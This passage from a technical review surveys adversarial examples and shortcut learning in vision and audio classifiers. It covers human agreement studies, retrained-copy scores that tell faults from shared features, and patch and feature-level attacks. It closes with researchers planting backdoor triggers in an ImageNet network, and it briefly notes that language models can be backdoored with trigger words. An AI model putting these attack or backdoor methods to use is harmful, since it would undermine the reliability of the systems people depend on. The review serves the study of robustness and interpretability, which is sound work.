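where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two models assign. The value is low only if the first model is confident that the image shows $A$ and the second that it shows $B$. Earlier work by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had changed pixels directly, and the images that divided robust models were often unrecognizable. To avoid this, Reznik and colleagues adjusted the inputs of the image generator BigGAN, so that all the images contained object-like forms. They used an evolutionary search that needs no gradients, so a model could not appear better by hiding its gradient.

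The experiment used four adversarially trained classifiers (two convolutional networks and two transformers) and eight classes, including lion, golden retriever and race car. There were 1,008 images, three for each combination of two models and two assigned classes. Sixty online participants each judged 168 images, and ten people judged each image. Participants chose between the two assigned classes without a time limit and rated their answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

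The table shows how often each model agreed with individual participants on images designed to make it and another model disagree. The last column takes confidence into account and ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

| Model | Robust accuracy (4/255) | Agreement with participants | Confidence-weighted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 42.2% | 51.3% | 0.10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 48.6% | 0.02 |
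| ConvNeXt-L | 60.1% | 50.8% | 0.15 |
| Swin-L | 62.3% | 49.3% | 0.07 |

Participants agreed with one another much more than with the models. The majority answer of the other nine people predicted a participant's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The models stayed near chance even on images that all ten people classified the same way and on answers that participants rated as certain. The confidence-weighted scores differed significantly from zero only for the two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L.

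The design means the four scores must average about 50%, because the two models being compared always disagree and participants had to choose one of their two answers. A single model could still have scored much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose answers followed one model's predictions, that model scored 85.5% to 87.9%. None of the real models scored that high. But two models that rarely disagreed with people could also score 50% each on images chosen because the models disagree on them, so the near-chance scores don't measure how often the models depart from human judgment.

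Models that were not used to make the images give a better estimate. On images made so that two other models would disagree, the same four classifiers agreed with participants 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 further models from near the top of the RobustBench ranking, none of which was used to make the images. These models agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, with a range from 60.7% to 73.2%. Pairs of participants agreed 81.3% of the time on the same images, 14 percentage points more than the models' average. The models agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time. Among these 17, models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often.

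The search selected images that divided strong robust models, so agreement on ordinary photographs would probably be higher. The study included no ordinarily trained classifiers, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training had brought the models closer to people. It does show that models with high robust accuracy can still differ greatly from people. Reznik and colleagues explain that adversarial training constrains a model's answers only within a small distance of the training images. Many images that people can classify lie outside that region, where the training doesn't directly constrain the class boundaries.

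### Monkey visual cortex and the evidence for a gain

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) did include both kinds of training in its comparison of models with monkeys. It used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of objects in eight classes. The recordings covered 100 neurons per monkey in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, two areas involved in recognizing objects.

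For each pair of classes, such as cars and boats, they found the weighted sum of neural responses that best separated the two. This sum gives each image a score, such as how car-like it is. They did the same with the second-to-last layer of each network, then correlated two observers' scores across images of the same class. A high correlation means that both observers order the cars similarly, from clearly car-like to doubtful. Because the comparison stays within a class, two observers don't get a high correlation merely because both can tell cars from boats. They also corrected for noise in the recordings.

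| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 ordinarily trained ImageNet networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 adversarially trained networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with one another | 0.69 |

Adversarial training did not make the networks more similar to the monkeys, although it made them much more similar to one another. Among ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys (correlation −0.70). The main weakness is the small biological sample of two animals with 100 neurons each, which makes the figure of 0.57 a rough estimate of how similar two brains are. Qian and colleagues warn against generalizing the results to people.

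Several results, however, favor robust models. Reznik and colleagues report a 2020 finding by Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte that when a robust model and an ordinary one disagreed about an image, people tended to agree with the robust one. Prince and colleagues found in 2026 that images designed with robust models controlled the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex better than those designed with non-robust models. Skrill and colleagues, also in 2026, found that robustness substantially improved predictions of activity in the human auditory cortex.

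Many of these findings are compatible. Most of the favorable studies compare robust models with ordinary ones, and robust models can be closer to people than ordinary ones while remaining far from them. The metamer results of Feather and colleagues show both. The comparison by Qian and colleagues is harder to reconcile, since it found no advantage over ordinary networks, possibly because the monkeys saw only unmodified images. Robust and ordinary networks differ most in how they respond to artificial changes, so a test without such changes could miss the difference.

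### How much of image space a class occupies

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* approaches the gap from geometry. It defines a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample the set, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it by gradient ascent until the network is confident enough. They then measure how many dimensions the samples fill. One of their two measures is the participation ratio:

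$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th main direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is $10^2/10=10$. Directions with little variance add little to $d$.

The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to each class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while the photographs of a class filled about 10. The paper calls this "exponential" misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network classifies vastly more images as cats than people would. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, and robust ImageNet models showed the same trend. The classes of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks still had about 250 dimensions.

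A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to every point, and this is how the paper explains adversarial examples. In a simplified model, the average squared distance from a random image to a $d$-dimensional set in a space of $D$ dimensions is at least about

$$\frac{D-d}{6}$$

With $D=3{,}072$, the formula gives 2 for $d=3{,}060$, 470 for $d=250$ and 510 for $d=10$. This supports the link between very high dimension and vulnerability. But it also implies that most of the possible gain in distance has already occurred once the dimension falls to 250, so the formula does little to explain why the most robust networks are still vulnerable.

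The sampling method probably accounts for part of the correlation. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, the samples keep nearly all of that variation, and the measured dimension is close to the maximum. A robust network requires larger changes, which replace more of the noise. The measured dimension therefore depends on how easily small changes alter the network's output, and robust accuracy measures this too. Ordinary networks still differ from people in confidently classifying near-noise as a cat. However, the figure for people comes from photographs, not from participants, who would also recognize drawings and damaged pictures.

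The paper argues that robustness requires alignment with people, at least in the number of dimensions, but its results count against the claim that robustness ensures alignment. Random samples from one highly robust network, with 71% robust accuracy, resembled their class in only a few cases, such as horse, dog and deer. These classes had 80 to 140 dimensions.

The evidence for the first claim is weaker than the title suggests. One network with 43% robust accuracy had classes of between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, and its samples were unrecognizable. A network can therefore be substantially robust even if its classes have many more dimensions than photographs do, though very high robustness may not be possible this way. A correlation between robustness and low dimension also doesn't show that robustness requires low dimension, because adversarial training could produce both. Low dimension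 wouldn't guarantee that a class contains the right images either, since a network might classify only a narrow range of images as cows and still require grass in them.

### People's sensitivity to small perturbations

All of these comparisons treat human judgment as the standard, as does the definition of an adversarial perturbation. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that if an adversarial example were any image that a model and people judge differently, no image could be adversarial for people. They instead took the label that people give the original image as correct and tested whether a perturbation could cause people to make errors under time pressure.

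Elsayed and colleagues built adversarial perturbations using ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added first layer that imitates the blur of peripheral vision. The perturbation budget was 32/255, large enough to notice on a screen. Each of 38 participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise masks, and chose between two classes such as cat and dog. In a control condition, the researchers turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its fit with the image. They found that perturbations that transferred well between networks also influenced people's answers.

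Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the perturbations raised the error rate by about 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down control. They also object that, in this design, a large perturbation might simply cover the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. With unlimited time, people still made more errors on the perturbed images (13.5% against 8.9%), so covering details may explain part of the effect.

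Their further experiments avoid this problem. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like a certain class. In one experiment, the photograph might show neither a cat nor a truck, with one version perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". Both versions were therefore damaged in a similar way, and neither answer was correct. The perturbation budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255.

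In all three experiments, each with almost 400 participants, people chose the version favored by the networks more often than they would have by chance. The difference was about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, and it grew with the perturbation budget. Perturbations that reverse a network's answer therefore also shift people's choices slightly but consistently in the same direction. The shift is far too small to make people mistake the object, and participants had to choose between two nearly identical images.

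Robust models can be used to find image changes with a much stronger effect on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) used networks to alter images toward a chosen class and asked people what they saw. Changes from a robust network, with an ℓ2 budget of 30, moved people's answers toward the chosen class, while those from an ordinary network had no targeted effect. The robust network's changes also did this more specifically than blending one image into another. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, that budget allows an average change of about 20/255 per color value. When the changes targeted two classes at once, people sometimes recognized both in the same image.

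Earlier work on more conspicuous images gave conflicting results. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could anticipate the labels machines would give to many kinds of these images, from static-like patterns to altered photographs. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak, varied greatly between images and people, and fell almost to chance after controlling for the choice of images and answer options. People may have made educated guesses from features such as color. This objection is weaker for the paired images of Veerabadran and colleagues, which differ only in subtle perturbations.

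The usual robustness tests remain valid despite these findings, since people still name the original object at a budget of 4/255 or 8/255. But the findings weaken the assumption that people ignore the patterns an attack exploits. In their causal argument, for example, Zhang, Gong and colleagues treated any change that does not alter people's decisions as a change in style. Yet a perturbation toward "cat" can contain a faint trace of a cat that people also detect, though they give it much less weight than the network does. At larger budgets, the trace can become strong enough to change what people see. A model that then changes its answer may be agreeing with people, so the only way to tell whether it made an error is to test human participants on the same images.

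The comparison with people is also unequal because researchers can use a network's gradient to find its worst errors but cannot do the same with a brain. Feather et al. and Reznik et al. both raise the possibility that each person has similar weaknesses that other people don't share. Feather et al. think this is unlikely to explain their results, because changes in training and architecture made networks much less idiosyncratic, which suggests that a recognition system can work without such idiosyncrasies.

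## Telling a shared brittle feature from a fault in one network

A successful attack may exploit a brittle feature that most networks learn from the same data, or a fault that only one network has. Only a learned feature can be a shortcut, so a tester who could exclude attacks that exploit faults would get fewer false alarms. Nakkiran's modified attack exploits faults deliberately, but it doesn't show what an ordinary attack has exploited. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, by Jennifer Crawford and colleagues, proposes a way to measure what the attack exploited for each perturbed image.

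### Comparing a network with its retrained copies

Networks that differ only in their random starting weights usually end up with very similar decision boundaries, which suggests that they rely on the same features. A perturbation that changes such a feature should therefore affect all of them, while one that exploits a fault should affect only the network under attack. Crawford and colleagues turn this into a score:

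1. Train the network to be attacked, and then four copies with the same architecture, data and training procedure but different random seeds.
2. Attack the first network and keep the perturbed images that change its answer.
3. Run the original and the perturbed image through the four copies, and average their class probabilities for each image.
4. Measure the distance between the two averages.
5. Divide it by the typical distance between unmodified images of the two classes involved.

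The distance is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two lists of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ with their average $M$:

$$JS(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i P_i\log_2\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\tfrac12\sum_i Q_i\log_2\frac{Q_i}{M_i}}$$

The distance is 0 if the lists are identical and 1 if they have no class in common. The division in the last step is needed because networks that give cautious probabilities produce small distances even between a real cat and a real dog. A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the copies' output about as much as replacing the cat with a dog would, and a score near 0 means it barely changed their output.

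In an invented example with only two classes, an attack makes the first network call a cat a dog. The copies give "cat" an average probability of 0.90 on the original image and 0.10 on a typical dog image, so the typical Jensen-Shannon distance (base 2) between the classes is 0.73. The table shows three possible results for the perturbed image.

| Probability of "cat" in the four copies | Average | Distance from the original | Score |
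|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.86, 0.89, 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.027 | 0.04 |
| 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.216 | 0.30 |
| 0.20, 0.05, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.677 | 0.93 |

The perturbation in the first row seems to exploit a fault in one network, and the one in the last row a shared feature. The perturbation in the middle row fools one copy out of four, and we can't tell from the score alone what it exploited. Crawford and colleagues expect real perturbations to lie on a continuum between the two kinds.

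### What ordinary attacks exploit at each budget

Crawford and colleagues attacked ResNet50s on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of projected gradient descent toward a chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10, with robust accuracy in brackets. The adversarially trained network used a perturbation budget of 8/255 during training.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
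|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% (66.5%) | |
| 3/255 | 39.6% (3.7%) | |
| 5/255 | 14.5% (0.7%) | 42.8% (78.8%) |
| 8/255 | 0.2% (0.7%) | 36.6% (61.6%) |
| 16/255 | | 24.5% (14.2%) |
| 32/255 | | 3.5% (1.4%) |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network look like attacks on faults at 1/255, but almost none do at 8/255. For an ordinary ResNet18 trained on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the share of successful attacks that look like this also fell, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

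Faults can remain at larger budgets even as their share falls. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.1%, so the attack at 1/255 fooled it on roughly 28 of every 100 images, about 18 of them with a low score. At 3/255 it fooled the network on about 90, some 36 of them with a low score. The number of apparent faults doubled before it collapsed. Crawford and colleagues explain that a fault often takes a smaller perturbation than a feature does, but that gradient attacks favor features once the budget is large enough, because predictive features shape the loss during training. When they used Nakkiran's loss at 16/255 to look for faults, they still reached the chosen class on 98.1% of images. The score therefore describes only what one attack exploited, and the network can have many other faults.

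The score is therefore most useful to a tester at small budgets. On the ordinary network, discarding low-scoring attacks removes nearly two-thirds of the successes at 1/255 but only one in 500 at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. On the adversarially trained network, more than a third of the successes at 8/255 have low scores, so a success at that budget is much more likely to come from a fault than on the ordinary network.

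### Does a low score really indicate a fault?

Two checks support this reading of the score. If a perturbation contains patterns of the target class, a new network should be able to learn from it, as in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. Crawford and colleagues trained new networks on perturbations built not to affect the copies. These networks reached only 11.3% test accuracy with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary perturbations.

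The other check applies to adversarial images the same kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes that the network saw during training. Training with these changes favors features that survive them, so a perturbation that exploits a learned feature should survive them too. At a budget of 16/255, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial images kept the target label after a random change. Of the images built not to affect the copies, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the original label.

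Both checks used perturbations made with Nakkiran's loss, which can add faint patterns of the original class. Those patterns would help an image return to its old label once a small rotation had spoiled the fault. The checks would be stronger if they used the low-scoring images that an ordinary attack finds at 1/255. Still, the difference between 95.1% and 3.9% is very large, and Crawford and colleagues suggest that random changes could be a way to recognize faults. This would avoid training extra networks, but the result would depend on which changes the network saw in training and how strong they were.

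### Removing faults with sharpness-aware minimization

These faults may be sharp minima in the loss for the wrong class. In the examples that Crawford and colleagues plotted, low-scoring images sat at such minima, so a small random change to the image was enough to move it out of the minimum. Around high-scoring images, the loss was about as flat as around ordinary photographs.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that favors flat regions of the loss, although it measures flatness by changing the weights instead of the image. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to improve ordinary accuracy. It looks for weights $w$ whose neighbors also have a low loss:

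$$\min_w\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le\rho} L(w+e)$$

Each training step computes the gradient twice. The trainer uses the first gradient to move the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, and computes the second gradient there. The trainer then returns to the original weights and updates them with the second gradient. On CIFAR-10, the method reduced one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%.

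SAM also makes networks somewhat more robust. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) reported in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 3.4% to 25.4% at an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, while clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 78.7%. They argued that SAM leads a network to learn more robust features, and proved that it shifts weight from the weak clues to the strong one in a version of the toy model of Tsipras and colleagues. The predicted shift is small, with their approximation giving a relative increase of about 6% for a weight perturbation of 0.3.

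Crawford and colleagues gave a different explanation. On CIFAR-10, SAM cut the share of low-scoring successes from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN, it cut the share at 3/255 from 34.7% to 0.2%. To estimate how large a perturbation must be to change a shared feature, they then followed the gradient of the copies until the perturbation fooled the network itself.

| CIFAR-10 network | Average ℓ2 size | Average ℓ∞ size |
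|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.013 (about 3/255) |
| SAM | 0.38 | 0.013 (about 3/255) |
| Adversarially trained | 1.61 | 0.051 (about 13/255) |

The SAM network's features were as brittle as the ordinary network's, whereas adversarial training made features about four times as robust. On SVHN, the SAM network's features were slightly more brittle. SAM thus seems to remove many faults but leave the features brittle.

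The scores might instead be higher because SAM makes the retrained copies more alike, so that they share faults they would otherwise not have shared. The number of successful attacks makes this less likely. Robust accuracy at 1/255 rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. If the two networks had about the same clean accuracy, low-scoring successes fell from about 18 to 4 per 100 images while higher-scoring ones stayed at 10 or 11, as one would expect if SAM had removed faults. A tester could therefore train with SAM before attacking at a small budget, so that a success would more often involve a feature of the data.

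### What the copies can and cannot reveal

Retrained copies of a network share their data, architecture and training procedure, and any of these could give all the copies the same fault. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, for example, no input is misleading, but attacks would still get high scores if they transferred because the networks had arranged their overlapping classes in the same way.

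More varied networks would make a stricter comparison. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) built three pools of MNIST classifiers. The networks in the first pool differed only in their starting weights. Those in the second also differed in data augmentation, training split and training procedure, and those in the third differed in architecture as well. For each test image, they estimated how many different perturbations an attacker needs to fool a given share of the pool. The attacker needed the most for the most varied pool, with a clear gap at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that networks differing only in their starting weights share more weaknesses than varied networks do. But the measure takes its highest value when no set of perturbations can fool enough of the pool,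 so the most varied pool could also have scored higher because its networks were individually harder to fool.

Varying the networks can make the test miss a real pattern, because a perturbation that exploits it may fail on the others, as the comparison of training methods by Li and colleagues suggests. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes constructed data on which two models are both vulnerable to small perturbations, but to different ones. The same paper explains this with a thought experiment in which two models learn from separate parts of the input, so an attack on one has no effect on the other. This matters for shortcuts that only some training runs pick up. If the attacked network learned a hospital's side markers and its four copies did not, a perturbation of the markers would get a low score, and the tester would mistake a real shortcut for a fault in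 one network. Crawford and colleagues warn that their assumption may fail where performance varies a lot between training runs.

The share of apparent faults at a given budget also depends on the threshold. In the invented example, the score reaches the threshold of 0.10 when the copies' average probability of "cat" drops from 0.90 to about 0.84. The copies still strongly favor "cat" at that point, so a score just above the threshold is weak evidence of a shared feature. Lowering the threshold to 0.01 reduces the share of apparent faults at 1/255 from 64.3% to 23.1%. With either threshold, the share falls between 1/255 and 8/255.

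Even a score of 1 shows only that the networks share the feature. Five networks trained on the X-rays that Zech and colleagues used would probably all learn to recognize the hospital, and five bird classifiers might all learn the harmless difference in ultraviolet light. Perturbing either feature would give a high score. Finding out which one the designers would reject requires examining the feature or testing the networks under different conditions.

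### Using attacks to detect overfitting to a test set

Werpachowski, György and Szepesvári (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting via Adversarial Examples*, used attacks to look for a different cause of misleadingly high accuracy. Researchers reuse the same benchmark images for years and keep the models that do best on them, so a model may fit the peculiarities of those images. A fresh test set can help check for this, but the new photographs may differ from the old ones in other ways.

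Their method estimates the same error rate twice from the same images. The first estimate, $\hat R$, is the ordinary test error. For the second, they try to turn each correctly classified image into an error by shifting it up to five pixels in each direction, and leave misclassified images alone. This creates far too many errors, so they give each one a weight:

$$\hat R_g=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i')\neq y_i\big]\,\frac{1}{1+n(x_i')}$$

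Here $m$ is the number of images, $x_i'$ is the image after the attack, and $n(x_i')$ is the number of neighboring images that the attack would also turn into $x_i'$. The weights are correct if a slightly shifted photograph is as likely to occur as the original. This is plausible for ImageNet but not for MNIST or CIFAR-10, where the objects are centered.

Suppose a photograph has four equally likely versions, and a model misclassifies only one of them, so its true error rate is 25%. The attack turns the three correctly classified versions into the misclassified one. Every version then counts as an error with weight 1/4, and averaging these weighted errors also gives 25%. If the model has been fitted to a test set containing only versions it gets right, the ordinary error estimate is 0, but the weighted estimate is still 25%. The test statistic is the gap between the two estimates, $T=\hat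 R_g-\hat R$. If the model is independent of the test images, this gap should be close to zero, however easy the model is to attack.

To decide whether a gap is too large to be chance, Werpachowski and colleagues compute the difference between the two terms for each image. With $k=\ln(3/\delta)$, they reject independence at significance level $\delta$ if

$$|T|>\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2k}{m}}+\frac{3Uk}{m}$$

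Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of these differences, and $U$ is the width of their possible range (1.5 for this attack).

The test was first applied to VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, and its 1.27 million training images. The model obviously depends on these images, and the test rejected independence with 99.9994% confidence. On the ImageNet test set, the p-value was 0.96 for VGG16 and 1 for 120 separately trained ResNet50s taken together, so there was no sign of overfitting. This is weak reassurance, because the test also failed to detect overfitting in samples of the training set about as small as the test set. Its power also depends on the attack. When the attack used the smallest successful shift instead of the one that caused the most confident error, the test failed to detect the overfitting even on the full training set.

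The method would also miss most shortcuts. A model that recognizes the hospital does equally well on new images from the same hospitals. It hasn't overfitted to particular images, so the two estimates should agree.

### Attacks restricted to realistic images

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) separated attacks by whether the resulting image is realistic, meaning it lies on the manifold of natural images. They built a dataset of letters in 1,000 fonts, randomly rotated, stretched and shifted by a known program, so they could calculate the nearest image the program could draw. For ordinary adversarial images, that nearest image was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had moved the image away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

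To keep an attack on the manifold, they changed the input of an image generator instead of the pixels. An encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers $z$, and a decoder turns such a list back into an image. The attack looks for a small change $\zeta$ to the list that raises the classifier's loss:

$$\max_{\|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta} L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),\,y\big)$$

For the letters, Stutz and colleagues used the known program that generated them as the decoder. For handwritten digits, clothing and faces, they trained a separate generator for each class, so that an altered image should still belong to that class. Typical altered images showed an 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. Such images were harder to find than ordinary adversarial images.

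They then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images and compared the success rate of each attack with the test error. More training data lowered both the test error and the success rate of the realistic attack, but it hardly changed the success rate of the ordinary attack, except on adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that a successful realistic attack is an ordinary generalization error. However, the ordinary attack had a very large ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and succeeded almost every time against one type of network, so its success rate could hardly vary with test error there. The link between realistic attacks and test error was weaker for images of clothing, and most of the altered faces did not look realistic, because the generators were imperfect.

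An attack that uses a generator to produce realistic images avoids false alarms caused by noise the classifier would never encounter in practice, as in the curve task of Kindermans and Staats. But the generator also learns the correlations in its training images. If those images show cows only on grass, it will keep drawing grass around cows, and a classifier that relies on the grass will pass the test.

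## Attacks that identify which shortcut an image or audio model uses

Testing a perturbation on retrained copies of a network can show that it exploits a feature the copies share, but not whether that feature is the cow, the grass or something people can't see. Inspecting the perturbation doesn't help much, because most pixel perturbations look like noise. A perturbation that people can describe is more useful because it suggests a hypothesis about the network's rule. If adding a patch of brick wall to a street scene makes the network report a car, it may treat brick walls as evidence of cars. Researchers can test this by adding other brick walls to new images.

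The test needs a control because any edit can disturb a network. Pasting a patch into a photograph, for example, covers part of the scene and creates sharp edges. The evidence for the hypothesis is therefore the difference in effect between an edit with the suspected cue and an equally large edit without it.

### Patches found through a simpler model

Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues (2021), in *Patch Shortcuts*, searched for such cues in a ResNet-50 that decides whether a street photograph contains a car. They used only its answers, as an outside auditor might have to. To find candidates, they trained a second, more transparent network as a proxy. This was a BagNet, which scores many small patches of an image separately and averages the scores, so each patch's contribution is directly visible. The procedure has three steps:

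1. Train the BagNet on the same images and labels as the ResNet-50. Both networks were about 97% accurate.
2. Collect the patches whose "car" scores are in the top 1%, and discard those that contain any part of a car. This requires a map that labels every pixel with the object it belongs to.
3. Copy each remaining patch, unaltered, into 198 positions of the image it came from, one position at a time, and check whether the ResNet-50 now reports a car.

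Many of the patches showed plants, buildings or trash cans at the side of the road. Inserting them raised the ResNet-50's rate of false "car" answers on these images from 10% to 20%. The table compares the patches with three controls.

| Inserted patch | Average number of positions (out of 198) that produced a false "car" |
|---|---|
| Suspected shortcut | 20.6 |
| Random patch without a car | 11.9 |
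| Suspected shortcut, replaced by its average color | 8.0 |
| Suspected shortcut, with its pixels shuffled | 5.3 |

Shuffling, which keeps the colors and the edges of the patch but destroys the picture inside it, removed about three-quarters of the effect. The ResNet-50 therefore responded to the content of the patches. But random patches had more than half the effect of the selected ones, so the selection identified only part of what misleads the network.

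Because it relies on a proxy, the method would miss a shortcut that only the ResNet-50 had learned, or one that spans more than a patch of 17 by 17 pixels. A BagNet also ignores where a patch is, while the ResNet-50 was most sensitive to patches on the road, especially in the oncoming lane.

### Recognizable changes from an image generator

Patches copied from a dataset can reveal only cues that the dataset contains. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, constructed new ones with the image generator BigGAN. Instead of changing pixels, they changed the numbers at an inner stage of the generator, which alters shapes and textures that people can recognize. They call the results feature-level adversaries. The search looks for the change $\delta$ that minimizes

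$$\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[L\big(C(A(x,\delta,t,l)),\,y_{\text{target}}\big)+R\big(A(x,\delta,t,l)\big)\Big]$$

At each step of the search, the generator produces a patch with the change $\delta$, and $A$ inserts it into a photograph $x$ at a random location $l$, with a random transformation $t$. The classifier $C$ processes the result, and the loss $L$ measures how far the output is from the target class. The term $R$ penalizes fine, noisy patterns. Gradient descent then adjusts $\delta$, and the next step uses other photographs and locations. The patch covers a sixteenth of the image and has to work on many photographs, so it can't depend on the details of any one of them.

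A search for a patch that makes the classifier output "fly" might produce a picture of a fly, which would reveal nothing unexpected. Casper and colleagues therefore added optional penalties that make the patch look like a realistic object from a non-target class.

In one example, the researchers searched for patches that turn "bee" into "fly", without these penalties. The patches contained colored circles, which suggested that the network classifies a bee with colored circles as a fly. However, the patches might have worked through some hidden pattern instead of the circles. To check, the researchers pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The network's classification changed from bee, with 55% confidence, to fly, with 97% confidence.

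Casper and colleagues call this kind of check a copy/paste attack. It confirms that a natural object can cause the error, but not how often it does. They tried up to ten natural patches for most of these attacks and displayed the six of 50 source images on which the target class gained most. The strength of a generated patch doesn't measure ordinary reliance on a feature either, because optimization can exaggerate the feature far beyond anything in normal images. Patches made from real photographs of the target class gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%, while ten of the strongest generated patches, printed and photographed next to everyday objects, reached 31%.

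### Changing one cue in synthetic speech

Researchers who suspect a particular cue can change it directly and leave the rest of the input alone. *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, July 2026) does this with detectors of synthetic speech. These detectors should respond to the traces that speech synthesis leaves in the sound. But in ASVspoof 2019, a standard benchmark, the silence around the speech also helps to separate real recordings from synthetic ones. Silence barely helps in the test data of the newer ASVspoof 5, whose designers trimmed the silence.

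Rubio and colleagues require two kinds of evidence for a shortcut. The cue must predict the label in the training data, which they can check without a detector. The detector must also respond to the cue, which they test by editing recordings. An edit made after synthesis cannot undo the traces that synthesis left, but it can hide them. Adding silence before or after the speech leaves the speech itself intact, so it cleanly tests whether the detector responds to silence. Removing all sound below 2 kHz also removes much of what distinguishes real speech from synthetic speech, so even a detector that follows the intended rule would do worse.

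The table compares the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, of two detectors with the same architecture. Both were trained on the 2019 data with random distortions, but only one was also trained on recordings with the silence trimmed. The costs are approximate, converted from the relative changes that Rubio and colleagues report.

| Change to all test recordings | Cost without trimming in training | Cost with trimming in training |
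|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Four seconds of silence before the speech | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Four seconds of silence after the speech | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Sound below 2 kHz removed | 0.14 | 1.83 |
| Sound between 2 and 5 kHz removed | 0.003 | 0.22 |

Adding silence before the speech multiplied the first detector's detection cost by about 64 but slightly lowered the second's. Adding silence only to the synthetic recordings harmed the first detector as much as adding it to all recordings, which suggests that this detector uses silence as a sign that a recording is real. Removing the low frequencies harmed both detectors, including the second, which no longer depended on silence, so this drop in performance is not evidence of a shortcut.

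The 64-fold increase exaggerates the effect because the original detection cost was close to zero. After the edit, the first detector was only somewhat worse than the second. Adding silence before the speech may also remove speech from the input. The detectors process about four seconds of audio, so if they keep the beginning of a recording, the silence pushes out nearly all the speech. Adding silence at the end would not do this, and it still multiplied the cost by 44, so it is better evidence.

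More training data did not remove the shortcut. Silence before the speech still raised the cost 16-fold for a detector trained without trimming on both the 2019 data and ASVspoof 5. The added training recordings had the same imbalance in silence, although the ASVspoof 5 test recordings did not. By contrast, one common method of telephone compression raised the costs of the two detectors in the table by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues interpret this as an ordinary change in recording conditions, which makes the task harder whether or not a detector uses the shortcut.

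### Can people find a trigger that researchers planted?

A convincing explanation can still be wrong, so these tools need testing on networks whose weaknesses are known. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet ResNet-50 by training it further on altered data. (The same can be done to language models with trigger words.) There were three types:

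- **Patches.** A smiley face anywhere in the image makes the network answer "bullfrog".
- **Styles.** Giving the whole image the texture of jellybeans turns a piggy bank into a "ruler".
- **Natural objects.** A fork that happens to be in the photograph makes the network answer "cicada".

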